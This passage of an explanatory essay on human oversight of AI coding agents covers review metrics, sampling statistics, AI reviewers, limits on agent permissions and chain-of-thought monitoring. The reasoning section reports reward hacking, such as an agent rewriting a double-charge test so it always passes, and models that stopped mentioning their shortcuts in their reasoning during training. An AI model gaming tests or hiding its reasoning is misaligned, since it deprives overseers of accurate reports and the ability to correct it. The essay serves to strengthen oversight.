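Developers can reverse a change that causes trouble. Reversals at the company fell slightly as a share of all changes, whereas one might expect them to rise if reviewers had started to let many more faulty changes through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such figures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

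A change is reversed only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of repairing it. The reversal rate can therefore stay the same while review gets much worse. In this invented example, developers submit 1,000 changes, 50 of which are faulty.

| | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that reviewers reject | 30 | 10 |
| Faulty changes that enter the product | 20 | 40 |
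| Faulty changes that someone notices and reverses | 10 | 10 |
| Faulty changes that remain | 10 | 30 |

The company reverses about 1% of accepted changes whether review is careful or superficial. People notice half of the faults that get through careful review but only a quarter of those that get through superficial review, perhaps because fewer people have read the code. An unchanged reversal rate could equally mean that the code has improved and needs less review. The rate also doesn't measure false alarms, since a good change that a reviewer wrongly rejects never enters the product.

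A sudden rise in reversals would still be a useful warning. But to judge the reviewers, the company needs cases with known answers, as the hospital does. It could plant faults in a test copy of the code and count how many the reviewers catch, or have a senior engineer spend a day each week rechecking a random sample of accepted changes. It could also trace each serious incident to the change that caused it and check who reviewed that change and how.

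### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, which gives overseers a new kind of transparency. Unlike a Shapley value, which is calculated separately after a prediction is finished, this reasoning is written as the model works. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers report that a leading model's reasoning often openly stated a plan to subvert the task, and that another language model was very effective at spotting this by reading the text.

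Such plans usually involve shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the job, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The agent at the online shop might change the test for double charges so that it always passes. Its written reasoning can show the developer what to check. If the agent writes "I will adjust the test", she can open the test and look. The OpenAI researchers left open whether such reasoning is complete.

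Google has since measured how a model's reasoning can become less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%.

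Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose by the same 26%.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent shortcuts | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

An overseer who relied on the reasoning would think that shortcuts had become about 10% rarer, when they had become 26% more common. However carefully she read, she could catch at most 64% of them, down from 89%. Searching only for suspicious words would have reassured her even more.

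The run was small and not part of any released model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the first model to leave them out of its reasoning. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

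A shortcut in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence that the model took one, but clean reasoning is only weak evidence that it didn't. If 50 of 1,000 tasks involve a shortcut and the model hides 36.4% of them, about 18 of the 968 tasks whose reasoning looks clean still involve one, so clean reasoning lowers the risk from 5% to 1.9%. But an overseer can't tell from the text whether the model hides 11% or 36% of its shortcuts, and would have to know how the company trained it.

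Other companies have made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed about 8% of the reasoning of its model Mythos to the system that assigns rewards in training. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. At OpenAI, automatic graders could read the reasoning of some recent models during training. Redwood reviewed OpenAI's analysis of the consequences in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with it. The review discusses evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring, so exposure may not always do as much damage as in Google's run.

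Future models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. Overseers can't read unwritten reasoning, so they also need a log of the agent's actions, including the files it changed and the commands it ran. The log is much longer than a summary and harder to interpret, but it doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

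### Outside review of AI companies

A customer's developer can't investigate how an AI company trains and monitors its models, but outside experts sometimes can if the company cooperates. Redwood Research's review, for example, drew substantially on discussions with OpenAI's staff. Even a skilled reader who has only OpenAI's published analysis lacks that information.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's conclusion could therefore become false once the models improve, even if its monitoring stays the same.

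The case partly answers the objection that Busuioc and colleagues raise to confidential access, because METR could publish an unfavourable judgement, although readers cannot check it against the examples. But companies can stop inviting reviewers, and Redwood Research asks staff at other AI companies to get in touch if they would like a similar review. A legal right of access would make such oversight less dependent on companies' goodwill.

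### Reviewing samples and totals

If people can't read everything an agent produces, they can read a random sample closely and look at overall figures for the rest. Faas and colleagues expect this kind of work to become more common as agents spread, and to be repetitive, as it was for the university tutors they studied.

Samples are good for measuring common faults and poor for finding rare ones. Let $p$ be the share of outputs with a certain fault and $H$ the share of those faults that the reviewer recognises. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she must read about

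$$n \approx \frac{3}{pH}$$

outputs. For a fault in one of 100 outputs and a hit rate of 60%, that is 500. For a fault in one of 10,000, it is 50,000. If the rare fault deletes a customer database, a monthly sample is no protection, and it would reveal the fault only after the damage.

A company can improve its chances of catching errors by sampling more of the changes where they would do the most harm, such as changes to payments or access rights. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that people no longer review. Overall figures can then show patterns that aren't visible in any single change, such as one part of the shop repeatedly needing repairs.

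People who review a sample of changes need enough expertise to examine each one in depth, because it stands for many that go unread. They also need basic statistics to choose a fair sample and to understand that finding no problems in 50 changes doesn't mean there are none in the rest.

### Using AI to help people check

AI can also read what people don't have time to and point them to likely errors. The company He and colleagues studied already relied on this for most of its changes. Scientific peer review offers some evidence of how well it works, since papers are also long and hard to judge.

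In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. They found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. AI is therefore a useful second reader, but an author who accepted all of these points would damage her paper, because nearly one in five was wrong.

Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Together, three AI reviewers criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. A second AI reviewer is therefore likely to add less than a person would. An AI checker may also miss the same errors as the agent it checks, as five models did when they all agreed with a haemorrhage tool's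 mistakes.

Surveys of authors and reviewers give a similar picture:

- After a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But 49.4% thought they had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.
- *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites trials at the conferences STOC and ICML in which authors received AI feedback on their papers. Among authors of theoretical papers, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

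These are opinions and not hit rates, but a gap that takes an hour to fix is probably real.

This approach can help most when the overseer couldn't do the work herself. She may not be able to find the fault in 600 lines of code, but she may be able to judge the claim that line 212 charges the card before the order is confirmed, especially if she can run the program and watch it happen. Few tasks have a check as reliable as the one in mathematics, where software can confirm every step of a formal proof and the person only has to make sure that it proves the theorem she wanted.

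Overseers who use an AI checker need to judge its specific claims, dismiss the wrong ones, and know what it tends to miss. Someone must also test the checker on both faulty and sound work to measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate. Developers should still review some changes without it, or they may lose the skill they need to notice its failures.

### Limiting agents to what people can oversee

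A company can also decide in advance what an agent may do, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. The shop might let its agent edit a copy of the code but not the live website, and prepare refunds but not pay them. A person would have to approve anything irreversible. The company could also let the agent submit only as many changes to critical code as its reviewers can read properly.

Limits on what an agent can do work even against errors that nobody would spot by reading its reasoning. An agent without access to the payment system can't charge a customer, whatever its reasoning. But the limits take away some of the speed that made the agent attractive, and whoever sets them has to foresee the danger. Steps that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. If the agent may edit the code and a separate program publishes every change that passes the tests, the agent can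 in effect change the live website.

The people who need these skills are mostly developers, security engineers and managers. They need to know which actions they can undo, turn a general worry into a rule that software enforces, and try to get around that rule before relying on it. Managers also need to be willing to reject output. The law seldom requires this in software work, because the AI Act doesn't classify writing ordinary business software as a high-risk use.

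Limits are the best protection against rare and severe errors, which samples usually miss and AI checkers may overlook for the same reason the agent did. For common errors that a company can easily undo, strict limits would do more harm than good, and AI checks combined with regular samples are a reasonable substitute. He and colleagues likewise advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may go through without human review. To decide this sensibly, a company must know how much its people can review well. The company in their study judged its success by the number of completed changes, which did not show that people were reviewing a smaller share of the code.
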